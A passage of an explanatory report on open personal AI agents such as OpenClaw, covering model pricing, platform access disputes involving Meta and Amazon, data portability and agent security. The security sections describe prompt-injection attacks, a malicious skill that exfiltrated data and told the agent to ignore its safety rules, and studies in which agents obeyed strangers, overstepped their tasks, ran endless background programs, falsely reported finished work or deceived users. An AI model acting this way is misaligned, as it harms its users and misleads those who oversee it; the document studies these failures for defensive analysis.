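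A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it often fails. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimates the cost of a task by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries costs three quarters as much as one that succeeds on the first, although PitchBook says it is not cheaper. The lower-priced model would cost more only if it needed more than four tries. PitchBook is right that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so retries succeed less often than the formula predicts. Retrying also can't undo some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person. The drop in quality from Claude to a small open model, over 20 points in OpenClaw tests, therefore matters more for some jobs than for others.

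Running a model at home removes the supplier but doesn't always save money. A $4,800 computer that lasts four years costs $100 a month before electricity, more than twice the $43 for Opus 5.5 in the example. Someone like Troy Hunt, who spent $854 on Claude in a couple of weeks, would recoup the $4,800 within months if a local model could do the work. For a household with lighter needs, the main benefit is that no company can change the terms.

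There is little evidence on which models OpenClaw's users chose after April. Before the April notice, when only the February terms were in force, travis.media wrote that most of the community was planning to move to OpenAI's subscription. In May The Next Web described three million users as "being funnelled toward ChatGPT" but didn't say how many had switched. Services that route requests to many models could compare each model's share of OpenClaw's tokens before and after 4 April, but their figures would leave out people who sign in with a subscription, whom the change affected most. A large fall in Claude's share, with little change in OpenClaw's total, would mean that users had avoided the change by switching to rival suppliers. If many had stopped using OpenClaw instead, Anthropic's rule would have harmed it, whatever the motive.

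### Prices that would show foreclosure

Competition lawyers call it a margin squeeze when a supplier that also competes with its customers charges so much for the input, and so little for its own finished product, that an equally efficient rival can't make money. On SemiAnalysis's June figures, 2.5 per cent of the usage allowance on Anthropic's $200 plan would cost $200 at API prices. A start-up that paid API prices and sold a Claude-based assistant for a flat $200 would therefore lose money on almost anyone who used it regularly.

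A gap that wide could squeeze a rival, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic means to. Megalaa and colleagues treat cheap subscriptions as a way to win customers, and write that OpenAI's generosity has repeatedly forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts. So competition between laboratories can produce the same gap as an attempt to shut out OpenClaw. A squeeze also requires that the rival can't switch suppliers, and OpenClaw has several to choose from.

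Anthropic's API prices are evidence against foreclosure. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. A company trying to drive out independent agents would be unlikely to cut the price they pay by almost three quarters. Anthropic also left the route through Claude Code open after June. On the other hand, it put Cowork, its own office agent, on general release in the same month that it ended the discount for OpenClaw. On balance, the April change looks like a response to rising costs that also happened to favour Anthropic's own software.

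Anthropic or OpenAI might in future raise API prices only for personal assistants, keep its best model for its own apps, or forbid API customers to build a competing assistant. Any of these changes would be harder to explain by the cost of computing and would suggest an effort to shut out independent agents. If the aim were to recover costs, the same number of tokens would use up the same share of a plan in any harness, and heavy users of the company's own agent would face the same limits as everyone else.

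SemiAnalysis predicts that companies could soon profitably serve models as good as Opus 4.8 for $20 a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If that happens and Anthropic still reserves its flat price for its own software, it will need a reason other than strain on its systems.

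## Whether platforms must let outside assistants in

Even with an affordable model, an agent needs access to its user's messages, calendar and shops, nearly all of which other companies control. To move the dentist's appointment, OpenClaw needed Telegram, Google, the practice's booking page and WhatsApp, and any of the companies behind them could have refused it access. Steinberger thinks an agent can usually get access by acting as its user, while FitzGerald thinks platforms will keep rivals out until regulators stop them. Disputes over WhatsApp and Amazon have tested both views.

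### OpenClaw's ways in

The most dependable way for an outside assistant to access a platform is through an official connection, such as the bot token Telegram issues. An anonymous map of OpenClaw's architecture from March 2026 also lists Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams as having official connections.

OpenClaw relies on unofficial bridges to connect to WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage. The WhatsApp bridge, Baileys, imitates WhatsApp Web, the version of the app that runs in a browser, so OpenClaw appears to WhatsApp's servers as another of the user's devices. The iMessage bridge needs a Mac that stays switched on.

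When neither kind of connection exists, the agent can use a web browser, as it did for the dentist's booking page. This works on many sites, but slowly. According to the same map, a browser step takes one to three seconds, while a command on the user's own machine takes less than a tenth of a second.

| Route | Examples | How the other company can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Official connection | Telegram, Discord, Slack, Microsoft Teams | Cancel the token, change the terms or start charging |
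| Unofficial bridge | WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage | Change how its app connects to its servers, or close the user's account |
| Browser control | A shop, a clinic's booking page | Block automated visits, ask for proof that the visitor is human, or close the account |

A user loses more when WhatsApp closes their account than when Telegram cancels a bot's token, because they lose touch with friends and family as well as a way of reaching the assistant. WhatsApp's terms forbid unauthorised automated use, so everyone who connects through Baileys risks losing their account. Sites can't easily block browser control completely, because they have to remain usable for people, but they can make it too unreliable to depend on.

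### WhatsApp and its rival assistants

Until January 2026, AI companies could offer assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which travel agents and other businesses use to message customers. On 15 October 2025, Meta published terms that would ban general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for giving Meta AI more prominence in WhatsApp than competing services. On 24 December, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms immediately because they could irreparably harm competition before the investigation ended, according to the authority's *A576* (2025).

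Meta then let rivals back in for a fee. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* reports that the Italian rate from 16 February was about €0.0572 for each AI reply, and that many providers, including OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft, had by then withdrawn their chatbots. In March Meta extended the offer to the rest of Europe for 12 months, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message depending on the country, Dataconomy reported. At those rates, a user who gets 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's maker between €29 and €79 a month, more than OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Plus.

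The European Commission had opened its own investigation in December. In April, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* set out its preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta had five working days to restore access on the old terms, free of charge. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

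The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019. Its competition chief, Ribera (2026), said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that without the order the market "could have tipped" before the investigation ended. She added that half of the companies that complained were American.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The main investigation has no deadline, but the interim order expires in June 2029 at the latest.

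Outside Europe, Meta has opened WhatsApp to outside assistants only where it had to. Its developer page, *WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), sets out charges for AI companies in markets where the law requires Meta to admit them. These companies pay to message users in Brazil but have been able to do so free in Türkiye since 15 October.

Americans can already use Meta's own agent, Muse, in WhatsApp, according to ClawBeat. The European order does not apply in the United States, so OpenAI would need Meta's consent to offer ChatGPT in WhatsApp there.

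The order covers only part of what OpenClaw does. The Business API gives an assistant its own number, which the user can message. It doesn't let the assistant read the user's chats with Maya or reply to her from the user's account. OpenClaw does both through Baileys, which the Commission has not told Meta to allow. A company that hosted OpenClaw for European customers could use the Business API to take their instructions, but the assistant's message about lunch would reach Maya from an unfamiliar number.

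### Why withdrawing access is riskier than never giving it

The WhatsApp case was easier to bring because Meta had previously given rival assistants access. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that when a dominant company refuses access it has never granted, regulators generally have to prove that competitors cannot do without it. The threshold can be lower when the company withdraws access it had already granted.

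A case about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens, set a similar rule for platforms that a company built for others to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies this rule to WhatsApp and concludes that Meta's new terms probably broke competition law by themselves.

These rules support FitzGerald's complaint that a platform that never opens to outsiders escapes scrutiny. Apple has never given outside assistants an official way to read and send a user's iMessages, so a competitor would probably have to prove that such access is indispensable. The rules also give a company reason to hesitate before opening a chat app to AI assistants, because it may find it hard to withdraw access later.

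Meta could still win. Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or just attractive, and on whether losing access to it eliminates effective competition. ChatGPT grew very large through its own app and website, which supports Meta's case. Small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, both of which Ribera mentioned, are better examples for the Commission. Steptoe also notes that the court suspended the Commission's 2001 interim measures against IMS Health within a few months.

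Meta's public replies have been about the burden of supporting rival chatbots. In December 2025, a spokesperson said that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). After the June order, Meta complained that some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

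The complaint about price has some merit, since carrying messages costs money and OpenAI can afford to pay. A fee tied to Meta's actual costs would address it. But the Commission restored a price that Meta had chosen itself. Meta also offered to carry the same messages for 5 to 13 cents each, which casts doubt on the claim that its systems could not cope, because a fee would reduce the load only by driving most of the traffic away.

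### Amazon's disputes with shopping agents

Amazon has tried to keep shopping agents out by blocking them and by going to court. Its public dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In March 2026 Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity under federal and California computer crime laws. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August.

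The federal law applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes their reasoning. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and loads Amazon's pages as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges regarded the assistant as a tool and concluded that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

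The judges also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then went back to the lower court.

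The ruling removed one of Amazon's legal means of stopping outside agents, but it did not require Amazon to serve them. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service and try to block agents by technical means. It had blocked Meta's Muse this way by 20 September. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

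The Perplexity ruling may protect OpenClaw better than it protects Muse. When OpenClaw runs on a home computer, its browser loads pages locally, much like Comet. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines contact Amazon's directly. A court might therefore decide that Meta, as well as the shopper, is accessing Amazon.

Amazon would then have a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which Facebook won against a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place and kept connecting after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon had relied on that precedent against Perplexity, but the judges did not think it settled the matter. Muse looks closer to Power Ventures, because Amazon has asked Meta to stop and Meta owns the machines it runs on. OpenClaw on a rented server falls between Comet and Muse.

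### Whether size is enough

Even Meta, with its billions of daily users, can't make Amazon accept orders from Muse. This matters because Meta is counting on fees from purchases, and Amazon is the largest online shop in the United States.

Amazon has commercial reasons for the block as well as the ones it gave. It has its own shopping assistants, and it earns a great deal from sellers who pay to appear high in its search results. An agent that goes straight to the best pushchair bypasses those advertisements. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, and it could show this by publishing requirements for outside agents and admitting any that met them, including its competitors' agents.

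If the large companies keep shutting out each other's agents, people may end up with one assistant for shopping, another for messages and a third for email. None of the three companies would then own the assistant layer the way laboratories hope to. Meta could also negotiate with Amazon, because it has things Amazon wants, such as advertising space and customers. A deal would give Muse access to Amazon while other assistants remained shut out.

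OpenClaw's foundation has little to offer Amazon in a negotiation, but its users are harder to detect than Meta's servers, because one household's browser on a home connection stands out much less than a large number of visits from Meta's data centres. This is partly why Steinberger is confident that an agent can access a site as its user. Relying on this is reasonable for a hobbyist, but it becomes less so as OpenClaw grows, because millions of agents that click in similar ways would give Amazon a pattern to look for.

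### What phones allow

Apple and Google have more control over phones than anyone has over a personal computer. Each iPhone app is isolated from other apps, so it can't read their contents or press their buttons. A rival assistant can answer questions in its own app, but it can't open the user's banking app and pay a bill there. App makers can offer specific actions to Siri and to Apple's Shortcuts app, where users can combine them. Other companies' assistants have no general right to use those actions as Siri does.

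Android is less restrictive and lets the owner choose a different default assistant. The owner can also give an app the accessibility permission, which lets it read the screen and tap on it. Google designed this permission for people with disabilities and limits how apps in its Play store may use it. Google's own assistant, Gemini, faces fewer obstacles. FitzGerald notes that it can already operate apps on the phone to order food.

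OpenClaw avoids most of these limits by working on a computer and using the phone mainly for chat. A program on a Mac can operate other programs once the Mac's owner agrees, which makes the iMessage bridge possible. The drawback is that OpenClaw can't easily use services that exist only as phone apps, and it can't take over the button or spoken phrase that calls up Siri.

Governments have begun to change this in small ways. Since a Japanese law on smartphones took full effect in December 2025, iPhone owners in Japan have been able to set the side button to open another company's voice assistant. The button starts the assistant but gives it no new access to other apps.

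Apple objects to wider access on privacy grounds. In December 2024 it complained that Meta had made 15 requests for access to Apple's technology under European rules, and that granting them all could let Meta read a user's messages and emails. The concern is fair, whatever Apple's commercial motive, because an assistant that can read the whole screen also sees messages from people who never agreed to this. Meta has since moved to restrict access to its own platform, announcing in October 2025 that it would shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp.

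### European law and the right to take data away

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives specific duties to very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Meta is a gatekeeper, but the Commission used ordinary competition law against it in the WhatsApp case. Steptoe explains that none of the Act's duties properly fitted the case. For example, WhatsApp must connect with rival messaging services, but that duty does not cover AI assistants on the Business API.

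The Act is more promising for phones. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that their own services use, subject to measures strictly necessary to protect the system. In 2025 the Commission specified what this meant for Apple, mostly for watches, headphones and other devices. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to do the same for Google, looking at the Android features that Gemini uses, among others, and aimed to finish within six months. Being able to start by voice, read the screen and act in other apps on the same terms as Gemini would help a rival far more than permission to appear in a menu.

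Data-export law addresses a different obstacle, the difficulty of moving a user's data to another assistant. FitzGerald wants users to have a right to export their memories, chat histories and uploaded files in standard formats that people can read. Europeans already have part of this right. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets people take the personal data they provided to a company and reuse it elsewhere. European regulators read this to include data that a company observes, such as search history, but not data it infers. A user who told ChatGPT about a nut allergy can therefore take that fact to another assistant, but the right does not cover ChatGPT's inference that the user hates early mornings. People can request a copy of such inferences under the separate right of access, but the company need not supply them in a form that another assistant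 can easily load.

The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring gatekeepers to give users, and any company they authorise, continuous, real-time access to the users' data. That would let a new assistant keep receiving current data from an old one instead of relying on a single download. The duty applies only to services the Commission has designated, and its first list, in 2023, included search engines, app stores and chat apps but no AI assistant.

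Export rights would reduce the lock-in that worries FitzGerald, but they can't give an assistant access to an online shop. A user could move ten years of preferences from ChatGPT to OpenClaw and still find that Amazon had blocked the browser.

### What would open the platforms

A final decision against Meta in Brussels, upheld on appeal, would make it harder for dominant chat apps to admit AI companies and later expel them. It would help assistants that users write to, such as ChatGPT, more than agents that act from the user's own account. In the United States, the more important ruling would be about contracts. Amazon's terms still bind its customers, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a shop may refuse a customer just because the customer uses automated software. A ruling that shops may not do this would give Steinberger's approach a secure legal basis. If courts instead upheld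 terms that ban automated software, a home user of OpenClaw would risk losing an Amazon account even if the agent behaved well.

A technical standard could address some of the platforms' objections without a court ruling. Each agent would present a digitally signed pass stating its user, what it was allowed to do, a spending limit and an expiry date. Amazon could then tell authorised agents from unauthorised ones and block a faulty agent without blocking the rest, although no standard obliges it to accept the pass. Some parts of such a system already exist, including the Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 that lets a service describe its functions to any agent that supports it.

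European banking has had rules on both access and liability since 2018. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks must let licensed companies see a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the outside company if that company was at fault. A similar liability rule for shops would deal with one of the hardest practical objections to outside agents, which is that the shop has to handle the returns when an agent orders ten pushchairs instead of one.

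Such a rule would favour companies over hobbyists. The payment companies need a licence and insurance, and a business that hosted OpenClaw for paying customers could get both. Someone who runs it on a spare Mac mini could not reasonably do the same, so lawmakers would have to decide whether an agent on its owner's own machine counts as an outside company. The Ninth Circuit's answer is that such an agent is a tool and the user is the one accessing the platform. That would spare the hobbyist the licence, but they would still have to pay for what the agent bought, such as the pushchairs.

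## Whether an open agent can be made safe enough

Amazon gave security as one reason for blocking Muse, and security is also the best argument for an integrated assistant. Most people can't judge a skill's code or set permissions sensibly, so someone has to do it for them. El Maghraoui accepted part of this argument when she said that integration matters more where security matters more. OpenClaw's bad security record supports integration only to the extent that openness caused the problems. Muse and dots also read strangers' text and act on their users' accounts.

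### Risks of any capable agent

Willison calls the basic danger the "lethal trifecta". It arises when an agent can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A stranger's text can then lead the agent to send the private data away. Strangers can't instruct an agent that never reads outside text, and there is little to leak if the agent has no private data. The assistant that moved the dentist's appointment met all three conditions, because it read the user's memory files, loaded the practice's website and could write to people on WhatsApp.

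Prompt injection has no complete cure, because a model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same stream. Training makes models better at telling them apart but can't guarantee that they will. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, advises developers to give an agent at most two of three similar powers at once, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Muse has all three, so under Meta's rule its safety depends on its checks.

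*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) sorts the dangers of such agents into four kinds, only two of which clearly relate to openness.

| Risk | Example | Effect of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A web page changes what the agent does | Little, since every agent that reads outside text has this weakness |
| Mistakes without an attacker | The agent deletes the wrong folder | Little, although an owner may grant wider access than a company would |
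| Malicious extensions | A skill secretly copies the user's files | Large where anyone can publish a skill |
| Faulty installation | Strangers can reach the Gateway over the internet | Large where each owner does the installation |

Even the last two don't follow from publishing the source code. Debian, a free operating system run by volunteers, has maintainers for the packages it distributes, and OpenClaw's developers could run ClawHub more strictly too. Public code also lets outsiders such as Tencent's security team look for flaws.

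### OpenClaw's security record

In January 2026 Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco tested a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. Their scanner reported nine security problems, two critical and five of high severity. The skill sent data to a server its author controlled, without the user noticing, and included instructions for the agent to ignore its safety rules. Someone had also inflated its popularity until it ranked first in the registry, so a cautious user who picked the top skill would have chosen this one. Cisco sells AI security products, and a single skill can't show how common the problem is.

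*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub and over 130 entries for OpenClaw in the public catalogue of software flaws in 2026 alone. Vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could use, are a milder problem than malicious code, and most are honest mistakes. Chang and colleagues cite research that found at least one vulnerability in 26 per cent of 31,000 agent skills, and eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* reports the results of an audit. Scanning skills before installation helps with both malicious code and vulnerabilities, but a skill's code can change afterwards.

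The *Agents of Chaos* study shows what can happen without any malicious skill. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines, four with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted permission to run commands. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks and tried to make them misbehave.

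The paper describes eleven failures. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or gave them sensitive information. One agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its own email to protect a stranger's secret, and it never properly checked that the secret was gone. Others turned small requests into background programs that never stopped, or reported that a job was finished when it wasn't. Some attempts to manipulate the agents failed. For example, one agent refused to help forge an email, and others recognised a malicious broadcast.

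The study was a search for failures, so it shows that they happen but not how often. It also didn't test an integrated assistant for comparison. Meta is unlikely to give Muse's users the unrestricted permissions these agents had, and an assistant that takes orders from one account holder is less likely to obey the wrong person. The false reports are harder to blame on OpenClaw, since OpenAI found the same fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

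*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw more systematically. The researchers tried 16 attacks on each of four open agents, mostly with the recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, but only seven worked on IronClaw, a similar agent whose developers made security their main aim. The tests used a mid-sized open-weight model, and several of the attacks on OpenClaw failed with stronger models. IronClaw is also open source, so its better result is evidence against blaming openness for OpenClaw's weaknesses.

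In August, version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install but left some of its weak defaults in place. The Register's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) criticised OpenClaw for leaving the sandbox off by default and storing passwords and API keys unencrypted on disk. The new shared sessions also lack firm barriers around files and network connections.

That criticism is fair. An expert can turn the sandbox on, but the new installer is meant for people who may not know the sandbox exists. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers warned early in the year that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Safer defaults would make the agent less convenient, because an agent in a sandbox can't tidy the user's photo folder until someone gives it access. But OpenClaw's developers can decide whether to make that trade-off without owning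 a model.

In March 2026 China's government restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. The restrictions were based on a judgement about risk, not a published test, but they fit El Maghraoui's distinction between home and work. A bank's agent can leak the records of thousands of customers who never agreed to take that risk.

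### Safeguards and failures in Muse and dots

Meta and OpenAI make most of these security decisions for their users. Their agents run on separate cloud computers, so a mistake won't damage the user's own laptop unless the user has let a dot work on it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists secure sign-ins, rules that users can set and "a separate check before dots act". Meta's equivalent of that check is the Sentinel.

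A separate checker is a sound idea because it only has to judge whether an action makes sense, not finish the errand. But if it is also a language model and reads the same malicious text, the same attack may work on both. Users would need to know how often the checker misses an attack. Outsiders can't easily measure this. Olieslagers and colleagues found that commercial assistants of this kind offered no way to run automated tests.

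Both companies also ask users to approve sensitive actions. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of approval in programming agents, using the same model throughout. When the agents could skip approval, the share of successful attacks rose from 29.2 to 95.6 per cent. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work, which explains why people are tempted to turn approval off. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tried 47 attacks on OpenClaw and found that, with human approval added, it stopped between 19 and 92 per cent of them, depending on the set-up. Neither result shows how carefully people read approval requests when they are busy and have already seen many that day.

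There seems to be no count of flaws in Muse or dots comparable to OpenClaw's, but that doesn't mean they are safer. Both products have been out for less than three months. Anyone can search OpenClaw's code for mistakes and publish them, while a flaw in Meta's cloud may become public only if Meta or a victim reports it. When Zhu and colleagues examined 40 programming harnesses for ten kinds of protection, they couldn't settle 112 of their 400 checks, and unsettled checks were more common among closed products.

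Isolation can also fail at integrated companies. Zhu and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that network isolation failed during cybersecurity tests. These were research set-ups, not consumer assistants, but the companies running them employ some of the best-paid security engineers in the world.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for integrated companies. Huamani reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns about the model. Besides deceiving users, it had trouble staying within the tasks they had authorised, according to a Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. A sandbox can't fix the deception, because an agent can lie about having paid a bill without trying to leave the sandbox. The model's maker is in the best position to find such a fault before release. But the decision protected OpenClaw's users too, so it is a stronger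 argument for having responsible model companies than for buying the whole assistant from one.

### Open and integrated agents on the same tests

No published test appears to compare OpenClaw with Muse or dots on the same attacks. The closest is *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026), which tested OpenClaw, four other open personal agents, and two programming agents, Codex and Claude Code, each running on its maker's own models. Two of the researchers work at Nvidia, which makes NemoClaw.

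In the first part of the test, the agent comes across harmful instructions while doing an ordinary job. The attack succeeds if the agent saves them in its memory or settings, or installs a malicious skill. In the second part, harmful instructions are already in the agent's files, and the attack succeeds if the agent acts on them. The table gives the results for two models. SeClaw and ZeroClaw are open agents whose developers focus more on security.

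| Agent and model | Saved harmful instructions | Acted on them | Ordinary jobs completed, first and second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 44.7% | 76.0%, 52.7% |
| NemoClaw, GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 20.0% | 68.7%, 32.0% |
| ZeroClaw, GPT-5.4 | 11.3% | 21.3% | 57.3%, 40.0% |
| SeClaw, GPT-5.4 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 39.3%, 37.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7%, 81.7% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 69.3% | 76.0%, 81.3% |
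| NemoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 68.0% | 76.0%, 71.3% |
| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7% | 30.0% | 75.3%, 64.0% |
| SeClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 50.0%, 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7%, 50.0% |

An agent's design seems to have mattered more to its safety than whether its developers also owned the model. Model companies make both Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code was far safer than OpenClaw with the same model, but Codex was no safer than OpenClaw and did worse in the second part. ZeroClaw, which no model company makes, was about as safe with Claude as Claude Code was, and it completed more ordinary jobs.

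The results call for caution because Codex and Claude Code are tools for programmers, and both models are older than the ones in use now. The two programming agents also seem to have been tested on a smaller sample, since 65.0 per cent of the 150 cases in each part isn't a whole number. The test is harder on OpenClaw than on the others, because the researchers kept only attacks that had worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figures can therefore be used to compare designs, but they don't show how often OpenClaw fails in normal use.

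Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 tests on OpenClaw and five versions packaged by Chinese companies. One was Kimi Claw, which is nearly an integrated assistant because Moonshot built it on OpenClaw's framework and runs it in its own cloud with its own model. When both used the same Kimi model, Kimi Claw protected passwords and private data better than plain OpenClaw. None of 15 attempts to send data out succeeded on Kimi Claw, compared with a fifth on OpenClaw. But eight of 12 attempts to break into other machines on the network succeeded on Kimi Claw, compared with one in 12 on OpenClaw.

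The other packaged versions varied just as much. Attacks succeeded in 61 of the 205 tests on ArkClaw, from the cloud company Volcano Engine, and in 113 on Tencent's QClaw. These totals overstate the danger because they include requests with innocent uses, such as listing a computer's network settings, but they still show that a company's packaging did not guarantee safety.

An agent that matched even the better results in these tests would be poorly protected against a persistent attacker. If one attempt in five succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten malicious emails has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If one in a hundred succeeds, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because an email that fails once will probably fail again, but an attacker can easily change the wording and send another.

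### Security as a separate layer

If OpenClaw's users can buy security separately, as they can the model, they don't need an integrated company for it. Nvidia's NemoClaw is the best-known attempt to provide it separately. Its runtime, OpenShell, puts an unmodified copy of OpenClaw inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. The agent can't change the settings that confine it, and a separate gateway checks its network connections against the owner's rules.

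In Pirch and colleagues' tests, NemoClaw blocked five of the 16 attacks, including attempts to overwrite the agent's program, steal stored passwords and open arbitrary web addresses. The other 11 succeeded, including attacks that leaked one user's information to another, used a skill to falsify the agent's memory, messaged people without authorisation and deleted NemoClaw's logs.

OpenShell protects the machine around the agent, but the agent needs access to its memory, so the memory has to be inside the container. That may explain why NemoClaw barely improved on OpenClaw with Claude in Li and colleagues' test. OpenShell also can't evaluate the meaning of a permitted action. If a user allows connections to WhatsApp so that the agent can write to Maya about lunch, the agent could send a message containing the user's medical history over the same connection. A rule that only covers connections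 would allow both messages.

NanoClaw, a smaller open-source assistant, uses containers from the start. VentureBeat wrote that isolation is therefore more basic to its design than to OpenClaw 2.0's, and that attackers have fewer ways in. A container limits the agent to the folders its owner has opened to it. Separate containers for separate people could also prevent the leaks between users that Pirch and colleagues found. But if one container holds a person's email, their private notes and a web browser, the agent inside it still has all the elements of the lethal trifecta.

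Companies can add identity controls, as Microsoft does by giving each Scout agent its own account. The IT department can then trace the agent's actions, shut it off without locking out the employee, and let it read the sales calendar but not the payroll. An agent that uses its owner's login has all of the owner's rights, and its actions look like the owner's in the logs. Identity controls limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but they can't stop it from misusing rights it needs for its job. For example, an agent that answers customers must be able to write to them, so a hijacked one could send them false information.

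Cisco has since built DefenseClaw, a free program that works on top of OpenShell, to handle the daily work of running these protections. Cisco says it manages the lists of blocked items and raises an alert "when something goes wrong at 2 AM". A household would still need someone who understands the alert, so a hosting company that looks after thousands of agents could make better use of the program.

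Stronger isolation usually makes an agent less useful. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, cutting programming agents off from the network reduced successful attacks from 57.1 to 0.8 per cent, but it also reduced the share of legitimate work they completed by 24.5 percentage points. A personal assistant would lose far more, since most of its tasks are online. Some restrictions reduce usefulness less. For example, blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced the harm from attacks and slightly increased the amount of work completed.

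OpenClaw's users can choose which model it runs, and that choice also affects security. Niu and colleagues put marked passwords in the workspaces of three open agents and ran 406 attacks with five models. With GPT-5.4, 70 per cent of the attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 22 per cent on the hardened SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 22 per cent succeeded on every agent tested, so switching models protected OpenClaw about as well as switching to SeClaw. Changing the model did not help against malicious plugins, which run inside the Gateway with its full privileges and succeeded every time on the agents without special protection.

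Nvidia or a hosting company can therefore supply part of the security for any agent, by putting barriers around files, passwords and network connections. Good judgement about which permitted action to take is harder for outsiders to supply, because it depends mostly on the model, with the user's approval as a backstop. An integrated company has an advantage there if it trains its model and its checker together, but the poor results for Codex show that having both in one company doesn't guarantee success.

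### Who is responsible for harm

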